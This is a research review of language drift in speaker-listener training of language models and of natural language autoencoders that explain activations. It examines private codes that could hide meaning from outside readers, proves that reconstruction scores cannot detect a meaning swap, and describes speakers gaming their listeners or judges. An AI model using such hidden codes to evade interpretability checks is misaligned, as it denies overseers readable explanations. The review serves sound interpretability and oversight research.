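Dutta and Dukkipati (2025), in *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities*, trained a speaker and a listener together on a game with 1,250 photographs. The speaker combined an image network with GPT-2, used GPT-2's full vocabulary and could send up to 32 tokens. It was trained on a set of 8,000 photographs before the game. The listener processed the messages with Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The speaker's captions scored 31.2 BLEU against human captions.

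When the researchers replaced Phi-2 with a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the score fell to 0.6. Yet the listener still ranked the right photograph among its top ten in 80% of games, which would happen less than 1% of the time by chance with 1,250 photographs. The players' language had drifted so far that the captions were gibberish to a person, even though both players contained a language model trained on English.

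The listener's design may explain this, but only partly. A small new network translated the language model's output into the form used for images, and it apparently learned to do so only during the game. The listener therefore started with a model of how English words relate to one another, but not of which words go with which pictures, and the two models could learn any matching that won the game. However, the listener with Phi-2 had the same kind of new network, and the captions stayed readable. A single comparison doesn't show whether Phi-2's size, its training or chance made the difference.

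The BLEU score also fell when there were fewer distractors, to 3.4 with 14. The captions there had been reduced to the colours of the subject or background. BLEU gives low scores to short, useful descriptions as well as meaningless ones, and these captions are probably not a case of drift, since the colours can be true and are often enough to pick one photograph out of 15.

A stronger speaker, the vision-language model Qwen-VL, showed no sign of drift. Its BLEU score rose from 44 to 46 after training on the game, and four other measures of similarity to human captions rose slightly too.

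### Captioners rewarded for answers

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaced the choice of image with questions about the image. It trained a speaker, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to write captions for about 75,000 images. A frozen language model that couldn't see the image used each caption to answer multiple-choice questions. The speaker's reward was the share of correct answers, and training also included a KL penalty. The researchers kept only questions that a vision-language model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it.

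This game leaves less room for a private code than choosing an image does. The speaker doesn't see the questions, so its caption has to convey many facts to a listener that can't adapt. The listener still has weaknesses, such as preferring some answer positions to others, so Xing and colleagues shuffled the options each time and averaged over several questions. With one question per caption instead of four, the trained speaker's average score in later tests fell from 48.4 to 47.3.

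Xing and colleagues checked the captions in two ways. In the first, a language model answered questions from standard benchmarks using only the captions. The average score rose from 39.9 to 48.3, matching a captioner 24 times the size. But the answering model was a fine-tuned version of the one that had supplied the reward, so this was a weak test of how well the captions work for an unfamiliar listener.

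The second check is more convincing. The researchers trained new vision-language models on the captions and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Replacing the captions in two existing collections with the new ones, while keeping the same images, raised the average scores from 56.7 to 58.7 and from 57.1 to 59.9. Models trained on captions in a private code would probably have learned little about answering questions in ordinary English. Neither check involved human readers.

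The same speaker drifted badly when a model judged the quality of its captions instead. One judge favored short captions, and the speaker ended up writing only ":description". Another favored long ones, and the speaker added long passages unrelated to the image. A judge can favor an uninformative caption, but answering questions requires at least some of the facts.

A reward for answers can still encourage a speaker to write too much, because any extra detail might answer a question. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) extended the method to video and added a term that gives full reward to captions of up to 2,048 tokens and none beyond 3,072. This prevents extreme padding but does little to encourage brevity. They also rewarded correctly ordered timestamps, in case the reward for answers weakened the captions' format.

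A reward for answers also doesn't penalise a false statement that no question covers. *CCCaption* (2026) adds a separate reward for correctness, using a vision-language model to check up to five queries drawn from each caption. This reward has a weight of only 0.05 because false statements are rare. *SafeCap* (2026) also sends captions to a frozen language model that can't see the image, but other models rate the answers, which may bring back some of the problems with judges.

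*CaptionQA* (2025), a test for captions, lets the answering model (the listener) reply that the caption doesn't contain the answer. This reply earns 1/K + 0.05 points on a question with K options, slightly more than a guess earns on average. Using this score as a training reward would make captions that merely prompt a lucky guess less valuable, provided that the listener could recognise nonsense.

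### Rewarding the process of understanding

Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, tested their speakers with people. The speaker, a vision-language model called Molmo-7B, had to describe a target marked with a red box in a photograph. The listener saw no box and had to point to the target.

They compared two kinds of fixed listener. The ordinary one was another copy of Molmo, which pointed to a place after reading the whole description. The other predicted where a person would look after hearing each word. Wright and Suhr had trained it on 16,982 recordings of people's eye movements. With the ordinary listener, the simplest reward depended only on whether the final point was inside the box. The gaze listener let them reward individual words, for example by

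r_t = ( d(g_{t−1}) − d(g_t) ) / d(g_0)

where d(g_t) is the distance from the predicted gaze to the box after word t, and d(g_0) is the distance at the start. Suppose the gaze starts 100 pixels from the box. If "man" brings it to 40 pixels, that word earns 0.6. If "pink" brings it into the box, that word earns 0.4, and anything the speaker adds earns nothing. The total can't exceed 1 however long the description is.

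In the human test, a text-to-speech program read out descriptions of 200 targets from each of four test sets, and about 600 people clicked on what they thought each one described. Three people heard each description, which counted as successful if at least two clicked inside the target's box. The last column shows success with Qwen2.5-VL, which was not used in training. It had to draw a box that closely matched the target, so its scores are lower than the human scores, and only the changes in score can be compared.

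| Speaker's reward | People | Words | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Molmo) | 75.2% | 15.4 | 45.7% |
| Final outcome, ordinary listener | 86.0% | 18.1 | 61.9% |
| Gaze reaches the target at any point | 80.0% | 9.5 | 51.8% |
| Gaze moves closer with each word | 75.5% | 4.0 | 51.4% |
| Words up to the first hit, gaze listener | 73.3% | 4.2 | 54.2% |
| Words up to the first hit, ordinary listener | 66.8% | 2.0 | 46.2% |
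| Human descriptions | 92.5% | 3.4 | 89.0% |

The second row supports the prediction of less drift. Rewarding only the outcome raised success with people by almost 11 points, whereas a similar reward in the clip-art game had lowered it by 16. However, the models were not the only difference between the two experiments, since Wright and Suhr also used a fixed listener and a KL penalty. When they removed the penalty for one of the gaze speakers, its training reward rose, but its descriptions shrank to one or two tokens and worked less well in tests.

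The gaze rewards made descriptions shorter, but the paper's headline result combines results from two speakers. The speaker that reached 80.0% used 9.5 words, and the one that used 4.0 words did no better than the original speaker. A simple length penalty may work as well as the gaze rewards. When Wright and Suhr added one to the outcome reward, the descriptions averaged 9.5 words and Qwen2.5-VL still found 61.1% of the targets, about 9 points more than with the gaze speaker whose descriptions were closest in length. They did not report a test of the length-penalty speaker with people.

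Imitating people also worked better than any gaze reward with Qwen2.5-VL. After training on about 88 human descriptions, Molmo scored 60.3% with descriptions averaging 3.3 words. Further training on gaze made it worse. The outcome reward also helped two other speakers, LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma, but the reward for moving the gaze closer lowered both their scores. Wright and Suhr blame the drop on settings they had tuned only for Molmo.

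Some speakers did exploit their listeners. One, trained with the ordinary listener and rewarded for moving that listener's guesses closer to the target, put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions, sometimes in the middle of a word. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the target. The spaces garbled the speech, and people asked to see the text 9% of the time, compared with 5% for the original model. Another speaker sent bare coordinates in fewer than 1% of its descriptions, which Molmo has learned to interpret but a person can't easily use.

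The last two trained speakers in the table also support the prediction about testing with other models. Both scored higher than the original with Qwen2.5-VL and lower with people, although only the fall to 66.8% is clearly larger than chance would explain. The speaker that fell to 66.8% often gave just "Man" or something similarly vague as its description. These descriptions are true and in plain English but contain too little information, and testing with a model was a poor way to measure how much a person needs.

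### Shortened labels and private codes

Penalising length can damage a speaker's grammar. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) had a small language model summarise a passage for a frozen listener, which then answered a question about it. A length penalty produced telegraphic summaries without words such as "the" and "of". A penalty on text to which the listener assigned low probability kept the grammar close to the original model's, but neither penalty improved it.

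People also drop words once they understand each other. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) give the example of telling a visitor to meet "on the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" and later just "on the patio". They wanted models to do the same. Their speaker, Gemma-3-12B, described the same four images over 20 turns, and both players could see all earlier messages and guesses.

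At each turn in training, the speaker wrote four candidate messages, and a fixed listener guessed the image from each. The speaker then learned to prefer the shortest message that led to a correct guess over any candidate that was longer or had failed. For example, if "man" failed but "man with kite" and "man in a red shirt with a kite" both worked, the speaker would learn to prefer "man with kite" to the other two.

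The researchers tested this speaker, along with others for comparison, in a total of 126 games with photographs and 120 with tangrams, abstract figures made from simple shapes. People played as the listeners. Its messages became 41% shorter over a game with photographs, while success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last round, people also responded faster to this speaker than to the others. A speaker rewarded only for success did well, but its messages became 7% longer over a game with photographs. One rewarded only for brevity did little better than chance with GPT-5-mini as the listener.

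Whether a shortened label is a convention or drift depends on what a listener needs to understand it. "The patio" puzzles someone who missed the first conversation but is clear to anyone who heard it. In one game, the speaker first described a tangram as having a "triangle tail" and later dropped this detail with no loss of success. The shorter label was still based on a description the listener had understood. No earlier message would have explained "Pagan Mix", which depended on one network's accidental response to two words.

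Success in later rounds isn't enough to distinguish these. Players learned the right answer after every guess, so with only four images a person could memorise that "Pagan Mix" meant the third one. Vaduguru and colleagues therefore also measured how many words in each message were new since the last description of the same image, without counting deletions. Their speaker's rate of new words was low and fell over the game, so it was mostly shortening its own descriptions. But an arbitrary label that never changed would also score zero after the first round, so the first description has to make sense too. A stricter test would be to show a newcomer the earlier messages without the answers. If the newcomer could then identify the image from the short label, the label would be a convention that others can learn.

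The speaker's weights also stay the same during a game, so its labels last only as long as the conversation. In the translation game, by contrast, "punk" came to mean "child" because training changed the speaker's weights, so that speaker would have used the word that way with any new partner.

The grammar is harder to classify. Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker increasingly left out pronouns, articles and prepositions, which counts as structural drift under the usual definition. But people also do this in repeated games, and the human listeners had no trouble with it.

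### Words invented on request

In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) used four existing models, including GPT-4o, as speakers without training them. They asked each speaker to describe one of ten images, which were photographs, computer-drawn objects, or real and invented flags. In some games they prompted the speaker to use normal language, and in others to invent a concise language first.

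When limited to one word, GPT-4o made up words even without being asked, for 46% of flags, 14% of photographs and 64% of the computer-drawn scenes. Some of these words, such as "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat", are easy to understand, but "blorple" is not. GPT-4o almost stopped inventing words when the limit was two, and Qwen2-VL never invented any in normal language.

When asked to invent a language, GPT-4o communicated more accurately than in normal language at every message length, for both flags and photographs. With about ten characters, it succeeded with 89% of flags, compared with 79% in normal language. But the character count excludes the lexicon that the speaker wrote first, which had an average of about ten entries, roughly one per image. One entry defined "Twinstar" as two green stars on a striped background. If the listener also has to receive the lexicon, the language saves characters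 only if the pair uses it many times. The invented language also resembles the codebooks that Kottur and colleagues' networks built.

Listeners that didn't know about the invented language scored 10 to 15 points lower with flags and 30 to 40 points lower with computer-drawn scenes. Carmeli and colleagues also found that models could make their messages harder for outsiders to interpret when asked.

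Fifteen people and all four models then tried to identify invented flags from GPT-4o's messages without seeing its lexicon. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

| Listener | Normal language, up to five words | Invented language, one word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93% | 48% |
| People | 85% | 43% |

The invented words explain only part of the drop in people's scores from 85% to 43%, because the messages were also shorter. But GPT-4o's lead over Qwen2-VL grew from 4 points to 23, so another copy of the speaker's own model evidently understood the new words in ways that a different model did not. That copy scored 28 points higher than people, and it would count as a held-out listener by the standard of the shapes game because it had never practised with the speaker.

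## Language models that describe activations to each other

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for examining language models. It trains one model to describe another model's internal state in words, and rewards the description only if a third model can rebuild the state from it. Carmeli and colleagues had to ask their models for a private language, but this method gives the speaker a reason to develop one unasked. The paper comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its researchers use the descriptions to look for things a model represents but leaves out of its answers, so someone outside the training has to be able to understand them.

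The internal state is an activation, the list of numbers that a layer of a language model produces for each token. In Qwen2.5-7B, each list has 3,584 numbers. These numbers shape what the model writes next, but a person can't read them.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of one model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations. The activation verbalizer, or speaker, turns an activation into text, and the activation reconstructor, or listener, turns the text back into an activation. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 processed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the first half of a rhyming couplet. The speaker, given the activation at the end of the line, described a playful verse that would probably end with a rabbit.

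Denamganaï treats this as a referential game in which the listener has to reconstruct the target instead of picking it out from distractors. The speaker can use a language model's whole vocabulary and send up to about 500 tokens. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, a message of that length could in principle carry about 8,300 bits. Fluent English of the same length carries far less, and a code that ignored grammar and meaning could use the remaining capacity.

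### The loss and the two updates

The program gives the speaker an activation by inserting it into a fixed prompt where a word's vector would normally go. The speaker then writes its explanation one token at a time. The listener contains only the target model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a final learned step converts the listener's last internal state into the reconstruction.

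If h is the original activation, z the explanation and AR(z) the listener's reconstruction, the loss is

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. They report success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / ( average of ‖h − h̄‖² )

where h̄ is the average activation. A listener that ignored the message and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the pair's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

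Each training step updates both models. The listener learns to predict the true activation from the explanation, through supervised learning. The speaker learns through reinforcement learning, with the negative of the listener's error as its reward. For the publicly released pairs, the program samples several explanations of the same activation and compares each one's reward with the average. If four explanations lead to errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, the average error is 0.30, so the first two explanations become more likely and the last becomes less likely.

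Within a training step, the listener is held fixed when the speaker's reward is computed. But the listener changes between steps, so over the whole of training the two learn jointly and can adapt to each other.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related to what the activation represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected two possible failures. The speaker might send strings that only the listener could decode, or it might copy the text that the target model had been processing, which would also allow a good reconstruction. The speaker can't copy everything, because the training texts were longer than the length limit on explanations, but it does sometimes quote whole sentences.

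### What kept the text readable

Starting with plain copies of the target model didn't work well. The speaker had never received an activation in place of a word's vector, and it wrote nonsense. In some early runs, the explanations became garbled while the FVE went up, as in the shapes game, even though these speakers started as capable language models.

The researchers therefore added a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one, listing the four or five features most useful for predicting what comes next. The speaker learned to write the summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the listener learned to produce the activation from the summary. This alone brought the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For one open model, Gemma-3-27B, the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day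 and a half on 16 high-end processors.

The warm start gives both players a shared way of linking words to activations before the game begins. Dutta and Dukkipati's pair, which drifted into gibberish, apparently started without one. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that knowing English isn't enough to prevent drift, and that players also need to start out using it for the thing they have to describe.

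The second safeguard is a KL penalty, which compares the speaker's probabilities for each next token with those it had just after the warm start (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). The penalty therefore pulls the speaker toward the style of Claude's summaries. That style persisted through reinforcement learning, including the short paragraphs with bold headings.

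Some structural drift still occurred. Writing quality declined steadily over training, which didn't surprise the researchers, because no part of the reward depends on good writing. The decline also seems to be partly a result of the reward's exact form. The researchers had based the reward on the logarithm of the error to limit the effect of a few very large errors. When they removed the logarithm in informal experiments, training was slower, but the text was much better written and more coherent at the same FVE.

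Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough optimisation would probably turn the explanations into a private code, although they haven't seen this happen after a warm start. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes many more steps than the last, and the speaker could drift away from English during any of them.

### Rewording the explanations

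A message can look like English and still carry a hidden signal, for instance in the order of its points or the choice between synonyms. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the bullet points in the speaker's explanations, paraphrased the text or translated it into French, then gave the new versions to the listener. If the listener had depended on exact wording, the FVE should have fallen sharply. It fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training went on.

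Two other kinds of rewriting, removing contradictory claims and condensing the explanation to two or three sentences, lowered the FVE substantially, and the gap may have grown late in training. Both remove information as well as changing the wording, so a large drop would be expected even without a private code. But the drop from removing contradictions does mean that the listener was getting something useful from statements a person would probably find confusing.

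Denamganaï ran a similar test with the released pair for Qwen2.5-7B, after predicting that the pair would have a private dialect. Another language model reworded explanations from 60 conversations without changing their meaning. The rewording moved the reconstruction by a median of 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the distance to the explanation of an unrelated conversation. Shuffling the order of the words moved it by 0.152, about seven times as much.

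Denamganaï concludes that any convention the pair shares must mainly involve word order, but shuffling also destroys ordinary meaning. "The user corrects the assistant" and "the assistant corrects the user" contain the same words but mean different things, so the order would affect any competent reader of English. The rewording result is better evidence, because a paraphrase should make no difference to an outside reader.

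Even there, authorship still had a small effect. When Denamganaï held the amount of rewriting equal, outside paraphrases did 0.073 more damage than versions that used the speaker's own alternative words (p = 0.041). And 5% of paraphrases did more than 0.25 damage although a model had judged their meaning unchanged, and a person reading the explanations could not have told which ones these were.

### A swap that no reconstruction score can detect

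These tests find codes that depend on particular wording. They could miss a code in which words have consistently exchanged meanings, and the FVE cannot reveal such a code at all. Denamganaï proves the point about the FVE with a relabelling argument. Suppose a speaker and listener use only the words "dog" and "cat". We swap the two words in everything the speaker writes, and the listener swaps them back before rebuilding the activation.

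| Text behind the activation | Original speaker | Original listener rebuilds | Relabelled speaker | Relabelled listener rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About dogs | "dog" | The dog activation | "cat" | The dog activation |
| About cats | "cat" | The cat activation | "dog" | The cat activation |

The two listeners' columns are identical, so the error is too. A person who reads the relabelled speaker's messages, however, is wrong every time.

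The general proof works the same way. Let σ be any relabelling that gives every possible text a different replacement, so that it can be undone, and let σ⁻¹ undo it. The new speaker writes σ(z) where the old one wrote z, and the new listener applies σ⁻¹ first. The round trip is then

AR( σ⁻¹( σ(z) ) ) = AR(z)

If the speaker relabels its explanations and the listener reverses the relabelling, every score that depends only on the round trip stays the same, including the FVE. This holds whether the relabelling swaps two words or replaces every explanation with a random string. Relabelling the text has exactly the same effect on an outside reader's success as leaving the text alone and changing how the reader interprets it. The reader's success therefore depends on whether the speaker's meanings match the reader's, which even a high FVE can't guarantee.

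The proof covers what a score can detect and doesn't show that training will produce such a pair. The KL penalty, which isn't part of the reconstruction score, does treat the two speakers differently, because after the warm start "dog" is the more likely word for a text about dogs. The pair would also lose reward at first if it began to swap the two words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results suggest that FVE is a poor guide for comparing pairs. They trained pairs for three Claude models and tested how much another model could learn from the explanations, for example about the person who wrote a prompt. The pair for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE but did best in four of the five tests. Each pair describes a different model, so the comparison isn't controlled.

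### Edited words and unfamiliar listeners

Changing a word and observing the effect outside the pair should reveal a swap of meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet about the carrot. They edited the explanation, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The listener turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the target model's own activation at the end of the first line. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

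If "rabbit" had privately meant something else to the pair, replacing it with "mouse" should not have made the target model write about a mouse. The method worked only about half the time, some of the resulting lines were odd, and only a few common words were tested. But the target model took no part in the game, so its response is evidence that those words had kept their usual meanings.

Outside readers could also use the explanations. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive and asked another Claude model to work out what it was. Anthropic reports that the investigating model succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read explanations of the first model's activations, even without the data used to implant the motive. Without the explanations, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for examining activations. An investigator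 couldn't get this help from explanations written in a code it didn't know, though two models from the same company may share habits of language that a person lacks.

Denamganaï came closer to the shapes game's held-out listener by swapping the listeners of two released pairs, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote a short, true account of each of about 95 conversations, and up to eight false versions of each account that changed one or two claims, such as "Python" to "JavaScript". The listener converted the speaker's explanation and all the accounts into activations, and Denamganaï measured how often the true account was closer to the explanation than the false ones were.

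Listeners can recognise some false accounts without any evidence, so Denamganaï repeated each test with an explanation from the wrong conversation and used that score as the baseline. The gain is the percentage of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that the right explanation closes. With the Qwen speaker, its partner gained 17.8% and the outsider, the Gemma listener, gained 18.1%. The table shows the partner's gain minus the outsider's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. A positive number means the partner understood more.

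| Speaker | True account in its original wording | True account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.3 (−7.4 to 6.8) | −5.3 (−18.3 to 8.4) |
| Gemma | +12.2 (4.5 to 19.9) | −18.0 (−31.9 to −4.8) |

Denamganaï finds no private convention in the Qwen pair and some in the Gemma pair, at least with the original wording. The Gemma result reverses in the last column, for reasons that remain unexplained. Gemma's own listener scored below its baseline there, so the right explanation helped less than one from a different conversation.

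The two pairs may differ simply because the Gemma listener, which is the larger model, is a better reader. That would hide a private convention in the Qwen pair, where it is the outsider, and exaggerate one in the Gemma pair, where it is the partner. If the effect is the same size in both pairs, averaging the two results cancels it and leaves a partner's advantage of about 6 points with the original wording. That would be a mild private convention on average, but the results would not show which pair has more of it.

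Gains of 18% are also too small for a change of listener to reduce them much. In an easier test, the listener had to tell the true account from accounts of other conversations. The Qwen speaker's partner gained 58% on this test and the Gemma listener gained 64%, so an outsider could use the explanations at least as well as the partner. In the shapes game, by contrast, changing the listener had reduced success to little more than guessing.

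The outsider didn't have to rebuild the activation in either test. Audrey Anurin did require this in an experiment that Denamganaï summarises, and found that a listener from a different model could still use a speaker's explanations. Performance was lower, by the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of what reinforcement learning had added. A pair that had risen from 0.38 to 0.71 would fall back to between 0.51 and 0.64. Part of what the speaker learns thus seems to help only its own listener. That part isn't necessarily a code, because some of it may be true information about one model's activations that another model can't use.

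### False details in ordinary English

The explanations also often contain confabulations (false details in ordinary English), which readers could mistake for drift. For example, Anthropic shows an explanation of the carrot couplet that quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. A person can understand the phrase, and the explanation can be wrong about the text without any of its words having changed meaning.

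Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations were right about themes more often than about details, and that even false claims usually had some connection to the text. One speaker, describing an activation from a passage about Korean historical records, named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

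A false detail can still help the listener. The wrong chronicle correctly indicates that the text is about Korean history, which may be most of what the listener needs to approximate the activation. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, and that the reward depends only on identification.

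Most individual claims have little effect on the reward, so training does little to correct them when they are wrong. Denamganaï describes an audit by Hiskias Dingeto in which reversing a claim made the reconstruction clearly worse for only about 2% of the important claims.

False and missing details probably also explain why the listeners in the swap experiment did poorly. A language model gained only 12% at separating true accounts from false ones when it read the Qwen speaker's explanations, about 26% with the Gemma speaker's, and 99.7% with the original conversations. Partners and outsiders both did poorly, so a private code can't be the main reason. The explanations identify a conversation fairly well but leave out or misstate many of its details. Since the game has no distractors, the speaker never has to mention the detail that separates a true account from a similar false one.

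One possible remedy is to reward true statements directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to check explanations of Qwen3-8B's activations, rewarding verifiably true claims and penalizing false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The speaker could avoid the penalty by making vague claims, which are hard to prove false. When they trained for 500 updates without the reward and added it only for a final 50, the claims became much more accurate. The explanations lost some sensitivity to concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations, but the other tests showed no clear decline.

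Bazzani and Mossing also tested how the explanations changed over 12 training runs. Every measure of usefulness improved over the first 100 updates. After that, the reconstruction kept improving, but readers of the explanations became worse at telling which period a book came from and which technique the model had used on a maths problem. These details may help the reconstruction less than others that could fill the same space. If so, further training would remove useful content even if every word kept its normal meaning.

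### The effect of the starting language

If the reward doesn't depend on whether a description is true, a pair that starts with false descriptions might keep them. Denamganaï reports a 2026 study that tested this with Qwen2.5-7B by changing only the descriptions used in the warm start. One pair learned from the usual summaries and another from deliberately implausible ones. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning, and a language model judged how many of their claims were plausible given the text.

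| Warm-start descriptions | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Implausible | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The pair that started with implausible descriptions ended up with nearly the same score as the other pair, although more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning made its descriptions very slightly more plausible, but it reduced the other pair's plausible claims to about a third of their original number. The speakers' language depended far more on how they started than on what they learned from the reward.

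One would expect this from the relabelling proof, although the second pair isn't an exact relabelling of the first. The KL penalty couldn't correct the second pair either, because it kept the speaker close to the implausible descriptions.

The fall from 21% to 7.6% differs from the finding of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who studied larger models with a different judge and found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. The study that found the fall tested a single small model, and Denamganaï notes that it didn't check how reliable its judge was. This uncertainty about the judge casts less doubt on the contrast between the two starting points, because the same judge assessed both pairs.

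It's unclear whether the second pair was using a code. Its listener may have learned that particular false statements go with particular kinds of text, in which case the words had taken on private meanings even though each sentence was normal English. Or the explanations may have contained a few correct details, such as the last word of the passage, and these were enough to rebuild most of the activation. Swapping the two pairs' listeners would help distinguish these possibilities. A listener that had learned from the usual summaries should do badly with a code of false statements, but it could still use a correctly quoted last word.
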